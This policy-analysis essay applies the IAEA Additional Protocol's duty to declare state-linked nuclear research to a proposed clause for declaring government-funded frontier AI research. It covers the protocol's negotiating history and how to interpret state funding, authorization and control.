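# Government-funded, authorized or controlled AI research as a category that states would declare

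## The Additional Protocol's research clause and an AI version of it

An Additional Protocol is a voluntary agreement in which a state gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) more information about its nuclear activities, and more access to them, than basic safeguards require. Safeguards are the reports and inspections the IAEA uses to check that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. In October 2017, 129 Additional Protocols were in force, according to *States’ Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, a memorandum for the US Congress (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017).

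The standard text is the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (INFCIRC/540, 1997). One clause requires a state to declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle that it funds, specifically authorizes or controls, or that others carry out on its behalf. A declaration is a formal statement to the IAEA of specified activities and their locations, which the state updates every year.

The same test could apply to research on artificial intelligence (AI). It would seem to cover research at a national laboratory but not at a company that spends only its investors' money. Much AI research falls between these cases, and whether the test covers it depends on how one interprets the Additional Protocol's wording on government funding, authorization and control.

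### Why the IAEA asks about research without uranium

Until the 1990s, inspectors relied mostly on what states told them. A state that had renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA, and inspectors checked the declaration at the facilities the state had listed. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspection teams uncovered an extensive secret weapons programme in Iraq. According to Kerr and Nikitin, yearly inspections of the declared facilities had missed nearly all of it. Iraq had carried out some of this work in buildings next to ones that the IAEA was inspecting, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history from Brookhaven National Laboratory.

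Research was another gap, besides undeclared buildings, because material accounts cover only nuclear material. A gas centrifuge, for instance, is a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the lighter isotope of uranium, which sustains a chain reaction, from the heavier one. Engineers can develop a centrifuge to an advanced stage without putting any uranium in it, so a state could go a long way towards an enrichment plant and still have nothing to enter in its accounts. Centrifuges are the first example in the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), which also mention equipment for separating plutonium.

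The research clause is meant to close that gap. A state acquires nuclear capabilities chiefly through its own research or imports, according to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016). The protocol provides for reports on both. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol*, another Brookhaven paper, says the wider declaration is meant to identify a state's nuclear potential, which is broader than its present stocks.

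Article 4 of the protocol rules out "mechanistic" or systematic verification, so the IAEA does not check every entry. Inspectors may ask to visit a declared research location, but outside nuclear sites they do so to resolve a question about the declaration or an inconsistency in it. An entry is therefore useful mostly because the IAEA can compare the declared research with the state's trade, its stated plans and whatever else it has learned. If the IAEA has no other information, it may not notice that a state has left out a project.

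### Two articles, two strengths of duty

Article 2.a.(i) of the protocol covers research that meets the state-link criterion, meaning that it is "funded, specifically authorized or controlled by, or carried out on behalf of" the state. Article 2.b.(i) covers some of the research that does not meet this criterion.

| | Article 2.a.(i) | Article 2.b.(i) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose research | Research with a state link | Research without one |
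| Where | Anywhere, including other countries | Inside the declaring state only |
| Fuel-cycle stages | All seven stages in Article 18.a | Enrichment, reprocessing, and the processing of certain radioactive waste |
| Strength of the duty | Firm: the state "shall provide" the information | Best-efforts: the state makes "every reasonable effort" to provide it |
| Content | General description and location | The same |
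| Timing | Within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, then an update by 15 May each year | The same |

Both articles concern only research that does not involve nuclear material, since the ordinary safeguards agreement already covers the rest. Article 18.a lists the seven stages: conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication, reactors, critical facilities (assemblies for reactor experiments), reprocessing, and the processing of intermediate- or high-level waste that contains plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233. It excludes theoretical and basic scientific research, and work on topics such as medical and agricultural uses, health effects and better maintenance.

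The IAEA reprinted the protocol with corrections in 1998 but did not change the 1997 wording of the two research articles or the list of stages.

The best-efforts duty allows for the possibility that a government cannot obtain what a private firm knows, while the firm duty, which covers only the state's own research, makes no such allowance. For four of the seven stages, private research with no state link falls under neither duty. If a private company designs a new reactor component without any state involvement, for example, neither article obliges its government to report the work. In those four stages, the criterion of government funding, authorization or control therefore determines whether a government must report research at all under these two articles.

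### What an entry contains

States describe their research at the level of a programme or project. The IAEA guidelines call for the following in each entry:

- the title of the activity and its project number, or some other unique label;
- the state's relationship or connection to the work;
- a brief description, which identifies who is doing what if several organisations take part;
- the objectives, and how far the work has met them;
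- the intended application, if the objectives do not make it obvious;
- any partner organisation in another state, and its location;
- the name of the organisation that carries out the research, with an address precise enough for an inspector to find it.

Research at several locations needs an entry for each. A project that stops during the year appears one last time, as terminated.

The guidelines include sample entries from an imaginary state, Ruritania. One describes a study of whether a laser method could enrich uranium. It gives little more than the laboratory's address, the project number, the team's plan to look at two commercially available laser systems, and an expected completion date of the end of 2003. It contains no designs or results, and the IAEA states that it does not need such details.

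Under the second item on the list, the government must state in writing its own link to the research. The list for Article 2.b.(i) has no such item. Under that article, the state instead names the private sponsor, if the sponsor is not the organisation doing the work.

The IAEA describes the guidelines as advice, and only the protocol is legally binding. The agency's 2016 guidance also has no legal status, according to its foreword. A government would therefore breach the protocol by leaving out a project, but not by leaving out the project number, which is only part of the recommended format.

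### The AI clause

Replacing the clause's nuclear terms with AI ones requires three definitions. Training is the process in which a computer adjusts the numbers inside an AI model until the model performs well on large amounts of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). A frontier developer is an organisation, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains models at or near the highest capability at the time.

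Frontier-relevant research is work that could raise the capability of the most capable general-purpose models, or cut the computation needed to reach a given capability. A training method that halves that computation would count, but a hospital's use of an existing model to sort its letters would not.

With these terms in place, a model clause could read:

> State X shall give the international body a declaration containing a general description and the location of all frontier-relevant AI research and development, carried out anywhere, that is funded, specifically authorized or controlled by, or carried out on behalf of, State X.

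The AI version keeps the state-link criterion, replaces "nuclear fuel cycle-related" with "frontier-relevant AI", and drops the words about nuclear material. In the protocol, those words separate the rules for nuclear material from the rules for research that doesn't involve it. AI has no counterpart to the rules for material. If states one day agreed to account for advanced chips or very large training runs, the AI clause might need a similar limit so that the same work was not declared twice.

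The argument for such a clause partly resembles the one for centrifuges. Researchers can use small models to test an idea for more efficient training, with a fraction of the compute that a frontier model needs. A body that monitored only the largest computing facilities could miss this work until someone applied it. The comparison is weaker at later stages, because a method that works on small models may disappoint on large ones, and finding out takes a great deal of compute.

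An AI entry modeled on the nuclear ones would be short. It might name a national laboratory's project on training efficiency, give the address, and describe the aim and the ministry's role in a few sentences, without any code, data or trained model. Location would be harder to declare than in the nuclear case, since the researchers may work in one city and use computers in another country. The guidelines' practice of a separate entry for each place would still apply, but someone would have to decide which places count.

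Deciding which research counts as "frontier-relevant" is a harder problem. The IAEA separates basic from reportable nuclear research by asking whether the research, if it succeeded, would have a direct application, and whether that application relates to developing one of the listed stages. Measuring the rate of a chemical reaction is reportable if the result is to go into a reprocessing method. In AI, the same study of how models learn may serve curiosity, safety and a commercial product at once, and there is no agreed list of stages to measure it against. A real treaty would have to settle this. Here we assume that everyone can tell which research is frontier-relevant, so that we can examine the effect of the state link alone.

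No binding AI treaty in force in September 2026 contained a duty like this. The nearest thing to one is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. Legal scholars consider it the first binding international treaty on AI, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. Albania became the twenty-first signatory on 15 June 2026, by the Council of Europe's count (2026). To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. By September it had one, which the European Union completed at a Council of Europe session in May (2026).

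The convention also has a different aim, which is to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The one overlap is that it has a separate provision for private actors and lets each party choose how to meet it, as shown by the EU's declaration on ratifying, which appears in the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*). The EU chose its own AI Act. That law and a few others already bind private developers, but they create duties that companies owe to regulators, which are different from a state's duty to declare research to other states.

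### How much involvement is enough

Suppose a company develops a large model with its own money. A year earlier, a public supercomputing centre gave the company's researchers a small free allocation of computer time, which they used to test one of the model's training methods. Must the government declare anything, and if so, what?

On the narrow reading, only the particular project that the state pays for, licenses, directs or commissions is state-linked, so the government declares only the tests on the public machine. On the broad reading, any state involvement in the research, however small, makes it state-linked. The tests were part of developing the model, so the government declares that development as well.

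The best evidence for the broad reading is the IAEA's own guidelines, under which the phrase is meant to cover "any nuclear fuel cycle-related R&D where the State is involved", whether the state acts in its own interests or for somebody else. The guidelines give "ownership, funding, administrative control or licensing" as examples of involvement. The first version, from 1997, did little more than repeat the treaty, and by 2004 both the IAEA and the states had found that they needed more than that.

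The examples go further than the treaty in at least two respects. They include ownership, which Article 2.a.(i) does not mention. They also include "licensing" without the treaty's qualifier "specifically", which suggests permission for a particular piece of research rather than a general permit to operate. Where the two texts differ, the treaty prevails.

Lawyers can consider the parties' later conduct when they interpret a treaty, so it matters whether states have accepted the IAEA's explanation in practice. The foreword records that nearly all states that had submitted declarations before 2004 had followed the guidelines. But those were the older guidelines, which lacked the explanation, so this shows little more than that states used the format. Somewhat better evidence is that the IAEA revised the text after consulting states and discussed it with their authorities in London in October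 2003. This gives the broad reading real support but does not make it binding.

In the sample entries, a "privately funded" laser study appears under Article 2.a.(i) because a government laboratory carried it out, so a project can fall under the firm duty without public money. The imaginary University of Ruritania appears under two articles. Its government-funded work on an oven for nuclear fuel pellets comes under 2.a.(i), while a design study on reprocessing in its chemical engineering department comes under 2.b.(i). Even a broad reading of 2.a.(i) therefore depends on government involvement in the research itself, and a ministry's grant to one group at a university evidently would not by itself bring in the work of other groups there.

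Shorter paraphrases tend to lose parts of the phrase. In its 2016 guidance, the IAEA describes the research under Article 2.b.(i) as "not government funded or sponsored", and Kerr and Nikitin describe the research under 2.a.(i) as "government-controlled". Neither is a ruling on the meaning, but both are reasonable shorthand for a nuclear industry in which the same ministry may well fund, license and own the work. In AI, a government more often has one of these links to the research without the others. It may fund a doctoral student without directing her research, or hold shares in a developer whose models it has never commissioned, so each part of the phrase has to be applied separately.

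## Why the firm duty stops at state-linked research

The IAEA's early proposals did not distinguish between state and private research. In February 1995 the agency suggested that states describe their nuclear research at nuclear facilities, training institutes, research centres, universities "and elsewhere", according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*. The United States had hoped for a broader declaration, and in June 1994 it assumed that the declaration would include subjects with both civilian and military uses, such as advanced lasers and materials.

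Over the next two years governments narrowed this a great deal, mainly because some of them, Germany and Japan most forcefully, argued that a state could not promise to report research it had no authority over.

The protocol went through six drafts. The IAEA's permanent staff, the Secretariat, wrote the first three. The chairman of Committee 24, which the IAEA's Board of Governors set up in June 1996 to negotiate the text, wrote the other three. The treatment of private research changed as follows:

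| Text | Research with a state link | Research without one |
|---|---|---|
| Draft 1, November 1995 | Declare it "to the extent known" to the state | The same |
| Draft 3, May 1996 | Firm duty | Firm duty for enrichment, reprocessing and waste treatment, and no duty for other stages |
| Draft 4, October 1996 | Firm duty | Best-efforts duty for enrichment, reprocessing and some waste treatment, and no duty for other stages |
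| Final text, May 1997 | As in Draft 4 | As in Draft 4 |

Most of what follows about the drafts comes from the second volume of the Brookhaven history. The US Department of Energy paid for it, and staff and consultants of a US national laboratory wrote it. It relies on the IAEA's summary records, which lack full quotations and leave out the private talks in which delegates often settled difficult points. The volume is still useful to lawyers with other purposes. Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), for example, cites it in a dispute about the IAEA's powers under the older safeguards agreements.

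### From "to the extent known" to "every reasonable effort"

Draft 1 already allowed for a state not knowing about some research, but Germany still objected. At the Board meeting in December 1995, it said that the planning and funding of nuclear work lay with "a multitude of individual bodies in industry and science", not with a central authority. These bodies had to obey general laws, but most of their activities needed no registration or licence, and the state gave many of them no direction. Germany asked which information a state had to supply in every case, and which it had to supply only if it already had it.

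"To the extent known" could mean that a government reports only what is already in its files, or that it has to search for more. It is also unclear whose knowledge counts, since a research ministry may know things that the foreign ministry does not.

In Draft 3 the Secretariat removed the phrase and separated research that the state "owned, funded or authorized" from other research. For most stages of the fuel cycle, the state would have had a firm duty to declare only the first kind. For enrichment, reprocessing and waste treatment, the duty would have covered all research, including a private company's work on a new centrifuge. The Secretariat explained that full information on these three areas would help it judge whether a state's declared programme fitted with its nuclear activities and trade.

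Several governments considered this too demanding. Canada told the Board in June 1996 that it would have difficulty providing the information. Japan said that states could not usually obtain such information from private firms, or guarantee its accuracy if they did. Egypt and Slovakia later proposed that the protocol exclude all research that did not involve nuclear material.

Germany and Belgium suggested in July 1996 that the duty be subject to national law, which was one way to meet these concerns. The Secretariat replied that a state could then neutralize the protocol by passing a suitable law. When the committee met again in October, the Secretariat reminded it that a state that joins an agreement undertakes to bring its own law into line and cannot use that law as an excuse for failing to comply.

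Japan had proposed a separate paragraph under which states would make "every reasonable effort" to report on the three sensitive areas. Canada pointed out that with this wording the protocol would not need to mention national constitutions. Germany argued that states should report automatically only on work that involved the government, and should have to make an effort to report on private work only when the IAEA specifically asked.

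The United States and most other speakers opposed moving private research to the weaker article. The chairman moved it anyway in Draft 4 but left out Germany's condition that the IAEA ask first. According to the Brookhaven history, the committee accepted that ordinary regulation, such as industrial safety rules, did not give a government enough authority to obtain the information. In January 1997 nobody objected to the change.

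Once private research was out of the firm duty, Germany also changed its position on national law. Algeria asked again for a reference to its own legislation in Article 2.a. Germany, with Spain's support, answered that most countries would have to adapt their laws to the protocol, rather than the reverse. This suggests that Germany's earlier objection was about private research, not about reporting to the IAEA in general.

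Mexico still disliked the new wording, which it considered imprecise and likely to create loopholes. The United Kingdom wanted it understood that "every reasonable effort" was a serious obligation, and the chairman kept the phrase on the basis that it implied a very serious effort. That gives some protection, but Mexico's objection was fair, because the article does not explain what a government must do if it writes to ten companies and only four reply.

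### "Linked in any way to the state"

The January 1997 meetings also addressed how much state involvement is enough. The chairman agreed with the United Kingdom that Article 2.a.(i) included all research "linked in any way to the state", and the committee's discussion of the article ended there. The chairman's agreement supports the broad reading and predates the IAEA's explanation in the 2004 guidelines.

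Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, negotiating records are a supplementary aid to interpretation, which lawyers use mainly to confirm a meaning or to resolve an unclear one. A short exchange in a summary record, with no formal understanding attached, carries less weight than the text and does not settle the matter. The committee could have recorded a formal understanding, as it did for the relationship between the protocol and the older safeguards agreements.

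The changes in wording point in different directions:

- Draft 3 had "owned, funded or authorized". Draft 4 dropped "owned" and added "controlled by, or carried out on behalf of". If any link is enough, the loss of "owned" makes little difference. If the list is complete, then state ownership counts only when it brings control or one of the other links with it.
- Draft 4 covered research inside the declaring state. The final text covers state-linked research anywhere, so a project that a government pays for abroad now falls under the duty.
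- The final text has "specifically" before "authorized", which Draft 4 did not.

The Brookhaven history describes the chairman's later changes to Draft 4 as only editorial, but the last two seem substantive because both affect which projects a state must declare.

### The argument behind the line

No delegation set out the whole argument in one statement, but the objections and the result fit the following reconstruction:

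1. A treaty should bind a state without qualification only to report what the state can find out.
2. A state can find out about research that it funds, specifically authorizes or controls, or that others carry out on its behalf.
3. A state lacks the legal authority to find out about other research.
4. The firm duty should therefore cover state-linked research and stop there.

On this argument, the strength of the duty depends on what governments can know, not on how dangerous the research is. A ministry that pays for an improved oven for reactor fuel must report the project. If a private company works on a laser method for enriching uranium, which is much more closely connected to weapons, its government need only make every reasonable effort to report it. In the final text, danger still determines which private research a government must try to report. It mattered more in Draft 3, where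 it was enough to create a firm duty without any state link.

The rules on access follow a similar logic. If a state cannot let inspectors into a location where state-linked research takes place, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA in another way. A government may well know about a project it funds in a private laboratory but have no right to let inspectors in.

However, where a state lacks authority over private research, its parliament can usually create that authority by passing a law. The Secretariat had said so, and the committee expected states to pass whatever laws they needed for their other declarations. The Brookhaven history describes the choice as one between a much weaker protocol and a large expansion of government control over private activities. The negotiators therefore stopped at state-linked research partly because of the burden of new regulation, not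 only because states were unable to regulate.

Article 2.a.(iv) of the protocol requires a state to declare the manufacture of certain equipment, including rotor tubes for centrifuges, even when the manufacturer is private. A government therefore has a firm duty to declare a private company's production of rotor tubes, but only a best-efforts duty to declare the same company's research on a better rotor. Governments were evidently willing to demand information from private firms when the activity was specific and easy to list. Research is harder to define and to notice, and far more organisations may be doing it.

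For AI, the same argument would put a small ministry grant for research on training efficiency under the firm duty but leave out a company's largest privately funded training project. The AI clause has no counterpart to Article 2.b.(i), so a government would not even have to try to report that project. The premise about legal authority may also be weaker for AI than it was for nuclear research in 1996, since the EU's AI Act and some other laws already bind private developers.

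### Do governments know what research they fund?

The other doubtful premise is that a state can find out about its own research. A funding body normally has a file on each grant that lists its title, recipient, address and aims, which is most of what a declaration entry needs. But the office that writes the declaration may not have the file, or may not realize that the project is relevant.

Some evidence of this comes from nuclear safeguards. *Tools and Methodologies to Support Implementation of the IAEA's Additional Protocol* (Kovacic, Cain and colleagues, 2017) describes how US national laboratories help other countries prepare their declarations. The paper calls the search for everything that a country might have to declare one of the country's most daunting tasks. According to the paper, a government may have good accounts for the fuel in its research reactor but not know that a university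 laboratory is doing research on the fuel cycle.

This is the judgement of people who have worked with many governments on the problem, but it is limited as evidence. They don't count how many projects governments missed, and they don't say that the university laboratory in their example receives public money, so its research may be private. The example does show that the responsible office can have gaps in its knowledge even in nuclear research, which involves fairly few organisations.

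AI research would probably be harder to track. Universities and many kinds of companies do it, often without special buildings or materials. The subject of a project can also change. Suppose a health ministry funds a group to improve the analysis of medical scans, and the group finds a way to train all kinds of models with half the computation. The ministry may not realize that it has funded frontier-relevant research.

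US law on inventions offers a comparison. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 allows universities and small companies to keep the rights to inventions they make with federal money. In return, they must disclose each invention to the agency that funded it and state in any patent application that the government supported the work. Agencies need these rules largely because they cannot see for themselves what their grants produce. Even with the rules, an agency depends on the recipient to report, and the recipient may forget or may not think the grant contributed to the invention. For AI, the records would be incomplete even if everyone complied, because researchers often publish a training method as a paper or code without treating it as an invention.

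A government's existing lists of AI systems would not fill the gap either. Executive Order 13960, of December 2020, required US federal agencies to inventory their uses of AI, but it exempted AI research and development, as well as AI in defence and national security systems. An agency could therefore complete its inventory and still have no list of the AI research it was funding.

There is a good reply to all this, which is that a duty to declare research would itself lead governments to create the records. Kovacic and colleagues describe how this works in practice. The responsible office does the following:

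- It lists the organisations that may be doing relevant work, including universities.
- It chooses sources to search, such as the organisations' websites, trade publications, local news and research journals.
- It writes search terms and decides who will search and how often. It might check the news every week and scientific publications once a year.
- It contacts any organisation it finds and explains the reporting rules.
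- It works through a set of yes-or-no questions for each activity to decide whether the state must declare it.

The office also records why it decides not to declare something, so that it can answer questions later. IAEA software lets the people who know the research write the entries and officials who know the protocol review them.

A government could do much of this for AI, and it can also make reporting a condition of the research grants it awards. For instance, it could ask each recipient once a year whether the work has produced a more efficient training method. This requires no new power over private companies, because researchers accept the condition when they accept the money. On this view, the premise holds even if a government doesn't already know what it funds, as long as it can find out by asking.

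That version of the premise is much easier to defend, though it does not cover every case. Conditions on new grants will not produce records for old ones, and a recipient may give a wrong answer in good faith. Money may also pass from a ministry to a university and then to a department, which decides how to spend it. In each case the state has a link to the research but may not learn about it.

Such gaps matter more under a firm duty than they would have under Draft 1, where a state that honestly did not know about a project could have relied on the words "to the extent known". The final text has no such words for state-linked research, so it does not excuse honest omissions. Governments therefore have a reason to organize their records before the duty begins, and they can start before they ratify. The United States signed its protocol in 1998 and brought it into force in 2009, and Kovacic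 and colleagues report that the Department of Energy and other agencies did a significant amount of preparation and training in between.

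## Funded: grants, fellowships, tax relief and loans

The Additional Protocol does not define "funded". If a ministry pays the whole cost of a laboratory's project, nobody needs a definition. But AI research often has several sponsors, and governments also support it in other ways, such as tax relief. To apply the word, a government has to answer four questions:

- Which kinds of support count as funding?
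- How large a share of the cost must the state pay?
- Must the money be traceable to the particular piece of research?
- How long does the link last after the money stops?

On the second question, part-funding is enough, judging by one of the IAEA's sample entries. It describes a three-year project at the University of Ruritania to write a computer code that simulates how a reactor uses up its fuel. The IAEA lists the sponsors as a group of private utilities and Ruritania's Ministry of Science and Industry, and places the project under Article 2.a.(i). The IAEA does not state how much the ministry pays, and the guidelines set no minimum.

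If the utilities had paid for the whole project, with no money from the ministry and no other link to the state, Ruritania would not have had to report it under either research article, because the best-efforts duty does not cover reactor research. The next year's sample entry adds a sponsor-approved side study of some missing physical data. Ruritania reports the study as part of the same project, without working out who pays for it.

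### Which kinds of support count

US law on inventions and international trade law both contain detailed tests for what counts as public money. These tests cannot settle what the protocol means, but they are useful to anyone drafting an AI clause.

The Bayh-Dole Act on federally funded inventions, part of the U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents*, applies to research under a "funding agreement", which is a contract, grant or cooperative agreement for work "funded in whole or in part by the Federal Government". Subcontracts count too, so the Act still applies if a university passes some of the money to another institution. Like the IAEA's example, the definition sets no minimum share of federal funding. But it covers few kinds of support, and excludes tax credits, for instance.

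The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a much wider list. Under its *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures*, a subsidy exists if a government or public body makes a "financial contribution" that confers a benefit. Contributions can include grants, loans, share purchases, loan guarantees, tax credits, and goods or services other than general infrastructure. The government does not have to spend anything, so a loan guarantee counts even if the borrower repays the loan.

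Under WTO rules, governments can act against subsidies on this list only if they are also "specific", meaning they go to one company or a special group of companies, as the US government's *Trade Guide* explains. Support is not specific if every firm that meets objective criteria receives it automatically, but a programme may still count as specific if a few firms get most of the money.

Both lists include grants, so they classify a university AI group with a ministry grant the same way. The group's basic support is harder to classify. A public university may use a general state subsidy to pay a professor's salary and heat her office. If that counts as funding, nearly every AI group at a public university is state-linked, whoever pays for its projects.

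Two of the IAEA's sample entries suggest that general subsidies do not count as government funding. The University of Ruritania's studies of reprocessing and of separating elements from radioactive waste are both listed under Article 2.b.(i), which covers research that the state does not fund, authorize or control. Neither entry names an outside sponsor, so the university apparently pays for the studies itself. This is weak evidence, because it is unclear from the guidelines whether the university is public. General subsidies would also be hard to declare, since a ministry may know nothing about the projects they support.

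### Tracing the money and ending the link

US agencies have long had to deal with projects that combine public and private money. A regulation under the Bayh-Dole Act, *§ 401.1 Scope* in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, distinguishes two situations.

When a company adds money to expand or complete a university project that the government already supports, the government's rules apply to any invention that comes out of it. The university cannot avoid this by keeping the two funds in separate accounts, because separate accounting is "not a determining factor".

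In the other, the company sets up its own project, closely related to the government's project but outside that project's "planned and committed activities". Inventions from the company's project are free of the government's rules as long as the company's project does not diminish or distract from the government's. The example in the regulation is a government project to expand scientific understanding alongside an industry project to turn that understanding into technology. The industry project may use the new knowledge immediately, since most inventions depend on many earlier research projects. Similarly, if researchers buy an instrument with government money and later use it in privately funded work, that work does not become the government's.

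The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is in charge of the regulation, proposed removing this passage, and two commenters objected, according to the final rule from NIST (2023). The passage was still in force in August 2026.

The regulation therefore traces activities rather than money. For AI, a government could do the same by comparing the research with the work plan in the grant file, without needing the university's accounts. This takes little effort, but some plans are so vague that almost any work on machine learning would fit. A group with a corporate sponsor could also write its public grant narrowly and put the work most relevant to frontier AI in the company's project. Under the US regulation, an agency can challenge a university's claim that an invention came from private research, and the university can appeal. An AI clause would probably need a similar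 procedure, since few people outside a group know where one of its projects ends and the next begins.

How long the funding link lasts depends on whether it attaches to the research or to its results. The protocol covers activities that "are funded", in the present tense, and the IAEA's guidelines call for a final entry when a project stops. This suggests that the link ends when the project or its funding stops, whichever comes first.

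Under the Bayh-Dole Act, the link to federal funding attaches to the invention and can outlast the grant. According to NIST's *Bayh-Dole Regulations FAQs*, an invention counts as federally funded if the researchers had the idea before the award but first made it work during the funded project. It does not count if they had already made it work before the award. A university that fails to report such an invention can lose its rights in it or become ineligible for federal awards.

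The protocol's approach suits AI better. If using a training method from a publicly funded paper made any developer's work state-linked research, the criterion would no longer separate state research from private research.

### A project with 8% public money

Suppose a university group has $2.5 million for a three-year project on cheaper ways to train language models. A company gives $2.3 million and the science ministry gives $200,000, or 8%. The group spends the money as follows:

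| Part of the project | Ministry | Company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments on a new training method | $200,000 | $150,000 | $350,000 |
| Tests of the method on larger models | $0 | $1,650,000 | $1,650,000 |
| Evaluation of the trained models | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Whole project | $200,000 | $2,300,000 | $2,500,000 |

What the government must declare depends on the rule:

- Under an any-share rule, it declares the whole project.
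- Under a 50% rule, it declares nothing.
- Under a tracing rule, it declares the small experiments only.

The 50% rule is easy to manipulate. If the group registers the small experiments as a separate project, the ministry's share of that project is 57% and the government has to declare it. The result also depends on how donations are valued. If the company donates cloud computing, counted at its list price of $1.5 million, the ministry's share of the whole project falls to 5%, although the ministry is as involved as before.

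A worse problem is that the ministry's share falls as private money comes in. A 50% rule would exempt a project with $100 million from the state and $200 million from a company, but cover one with $6,000 from the state and $4,000 from a company. The larger project is far more likely to affect the frontier.

The WTO agreement originally presumed serious harm to other countries if subsidies exceeded 5% of a product's value, and it needed a separate annex to explain the calculation. That provision has since lapsed.

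The tracing rule accurately captures what the ministry bought but leaves out the tests on larger models. The international body would learn that the group is trying a new training method but might never learn that it works. The ministry's money is also partly interchangeable with the company's. Without the $200,000, the company might have paid for the small experiments itself and had less left for the larger tests.

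The any-share rule is the only one of the three that fits the IAEA's reactor-code entry, which covers the whole project. Governments would still have to decide where a project ends, and they could use the work plan to do so. In this example, the government would declare all three parts if the ministry's grant agreement describes them all, and only the small experiments if it describes only those.

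### Five harder cases

The narrow and broad readings of the state link give these results:

| Case | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| A doctoral student on a state fellowship joins a company's project | Her own funded research, but not the company's project | The company's project too, while the fellowship pays her |
| A professor has a small defence grant and a large industry gift | The project in the grant's work plan, including any part that the gift pays for | Separate gift-funded work too, if it uses staff or equipment that the grant pays for |
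| A company claims a research tax credit | Nothing | The research for which it claims the credit |
| The state guarantees a loan for a data centre | Nothing | The borrower's research in the data centre, while the guarantee lasts |
| A start-up builds on work from an expired grant | Nothing | Nothing, unless the state supports the start-up in some new way |

Under another section of the U.S. Code, an agency that gives a scholarship, fellowship or training grant mainly for education cannot claim rights in the student's inventions. An AI clause could copy this exemption, but a declaration would not take anything away from a doctoral student. A better argument for an exemption is that the ministry may not know what the company is doing and cannot make the company tell it. Governments made a similar argument when they kept private nuclear research out of the firm duty to declare.

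Cases like the professor's are fairly common. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) examined papers from three major conferences between 2015 and 2019. Of the papers written entirely by university researchers, roughly 15–20% mentioned a company in the acknowledgements. Some of these acknowledgements may have been for something other than money, so the figure is an upper limit on acknowledged corporate funding.

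If the grant and the gift pay for the same project, both readings give the same result, whatever the size of the gift. The readings differ when the projects are separate on paper but share a research assistant or a set of computers. The US regulation would exclude the gift-funded project as long as it did not interfere with the government-funded one.

A tax credit is a financial contribution under WTO rules, but a credit open to every company on fixed terms is generally not specific. The structure of the protocol gives a stronger reason not to count general tax relief as funding. If it counted, most companies' research in a country with a general research credit could move into the firm duty, and little would remain for Article 2.b.(i). The negotiators spent months creating that weaker duty for private research, and it is hard to believe they meant tax relief to remove most of that research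 from it. Even a broad reading of "funded" should therefore exclude general relief. A credit that only a few chosen AI developers can claim would be different, because the government has decided whom to support.

The state guarantee for the data centre lets the company borrow more cheaply, but the loan pays for buildings and chips that the company may use for many purposes, including ordinary customer service. Under the US rule on instruments, the company's later research would count as private. The comparison with instruments is weaker for AI, since computing is a large part of the cost of training a frontier model and a data centre contributes more to the result than most laboratory instruments do. If the guarantee required the company to train a particular model, the training would be state-linked even on the narrow reading.

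The two readings give the same result for a start-up, but that result is unsatisfactory. Suppose a publicly funded group finds a way to halve the cost of training and its members leave to found a company. The work disappears from the declaration after its final entry, just as the company begins to apply it on a larger scale. A drafter could reduce the gap by requiring the final entry to name any company continuing the work, so that the international body would at least know where to direct its questions.

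### How many projects an any-share rule would reach

Researchers usually name their funders in the acknowledgements of published papers. These acknowledgements are a better guide to how many projects a government has to declare than its total budget for AI grants, which would not show the number of projects.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, public or non-profit bodies funded 51% of the papers and companies funded 10%. In machine learning, the field closest to training frontier models, the public and non-profit share was 36%.

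These figures group governments with charities and leave out NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The two overall shares add up to the 61% of papers that had any funder, so a paper with both kinds of funding apparently appears in only one group. A rule that covers research with any share of government funding might therefore also cover some papers in the industry group.

A newer and broader study is Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), *Open Science, Closed Models*. It covers 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025, in all fields of science, that cite at least one foundation model, which is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. The funding was as follows:

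| Funding that the paper acknowledges | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Public only | 36.8% |
| Public and private | 12.2% |
| Private only | 2.6% |
| None that the researchers could identify | 48.3% |

At least 49% of the papers therefore received some public money. About a quarter of those also had private money, so whether they count could depend on the choice between an any-share rule and a 50% rule. Acknowledgements rarely give amounts, so they can't be used to work out how many of these papers would pass a 50% test.

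The true share with public money could be higher, since 44% of the papers had no funding section or acknowledgement. But Trišović and Sivaloganathan count universities as public funders, and a university's own money may not be state funding under the protocol.

The share of papers that acknowledge public money also varies by country. Among papers from 2023 to 2025, it was about 64% for those with authors only in China and 37% for those from a group of mostly low- and middle-income countries. A rule that counted any amount of public funding would therefore cover a larger part of China's academic AI research than of most other countries'. In computer science worldwide, the share fell from 52.5% in 2018–2022 to 44.8% in 2023–2025.

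The study's collection, which grew by an average of 23,494 papers a year in 2023–2025, gives a rough idea of the burden of declaring this research. If 49% had public money, about 11,500 publicly funded papers were added each year. Most have little to do with the frontier, since nearly two-thirds of all papers in the study mention a model only in passing. About 15% of recent papers modified a model or built on one, which leaves roughly 1,700 publicly funded papers a year worldwide. Many of these will be about uses such as medical imaging, and several may come from one project. The estimate misses some relevant work, such as unpublished research and papers whose full text was unavailable.

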